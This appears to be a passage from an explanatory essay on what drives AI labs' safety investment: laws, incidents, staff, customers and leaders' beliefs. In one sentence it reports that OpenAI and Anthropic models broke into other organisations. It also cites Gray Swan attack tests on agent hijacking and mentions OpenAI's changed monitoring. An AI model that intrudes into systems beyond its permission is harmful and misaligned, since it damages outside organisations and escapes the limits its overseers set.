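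However, a law can more easily require a framework than ensure that it is strong. California makes developers publish a revised framework within thirty days of an important change and justify the revision, and companies that follow the EU's code must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that neither requires companies to list each change, so a lab can give a reasonable-sounding justification without saying which promises it has dropped. An Illinois law goes further and requires independent audits. Such laws set a minimum that leaders can exceed, so if the laws work well, they should raise scores most at labs with sceptical leaders.

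Very different labs also respond to incidents in similar ways. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools once governments began to investigate.

The labs' responses to incidents mostly dealt with the kind of harm that had just occurred. xAI fixed an image tool but did not build a safety team. OpenAI went further and changed how it monitors its most capable models, perhaps because its chief executive already believed that AI could become uncontrollable. An incident probably prompts a larger response at a lab whose leader sees it as a warning of something worse, so the effects of incidents and leaders' beliefs are hard to separate.

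Employees can strengthen the influence of a founder's beliefs. Safety researchers prefer to work where they expect support, so Jan Leike moved to Anthropic when OpenAI disappointed him. Such moves widen the difference between labs even when their leaders' views stay the same. Staff have most influence where they are hard to replace, as they were at OpenAI in 2023. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond most to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The index may therefore put some pressure on labs that need good researchers.

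Customers pay for protection against harms they would suffer themselves. A business that lets an AI agent read its email cares whether strangers can take control of the agent. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model and less than 3% of the time against Google's best models. Kolter hopes such comparisons will start a "race to the top". They might for this type of risk, because customers can see the difference and buy the safer product.

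Customers don't choose a model for its developer's plan to control superintelligence, the law requires little on this subject, and no incident has yet forced a lab to produce such a plan. If leaders' beliefs affect safety investment anywhere, they should do so here. In the Future of Life Institute's grades for existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The three that passed have different kinds of funding, but their leaders had all warned of extinction. They earned their grades mainly through research and support for outside researchers. xAI is the only lab with a worried leader that received an F, which shows that stated belief alone doesn't produce this research.
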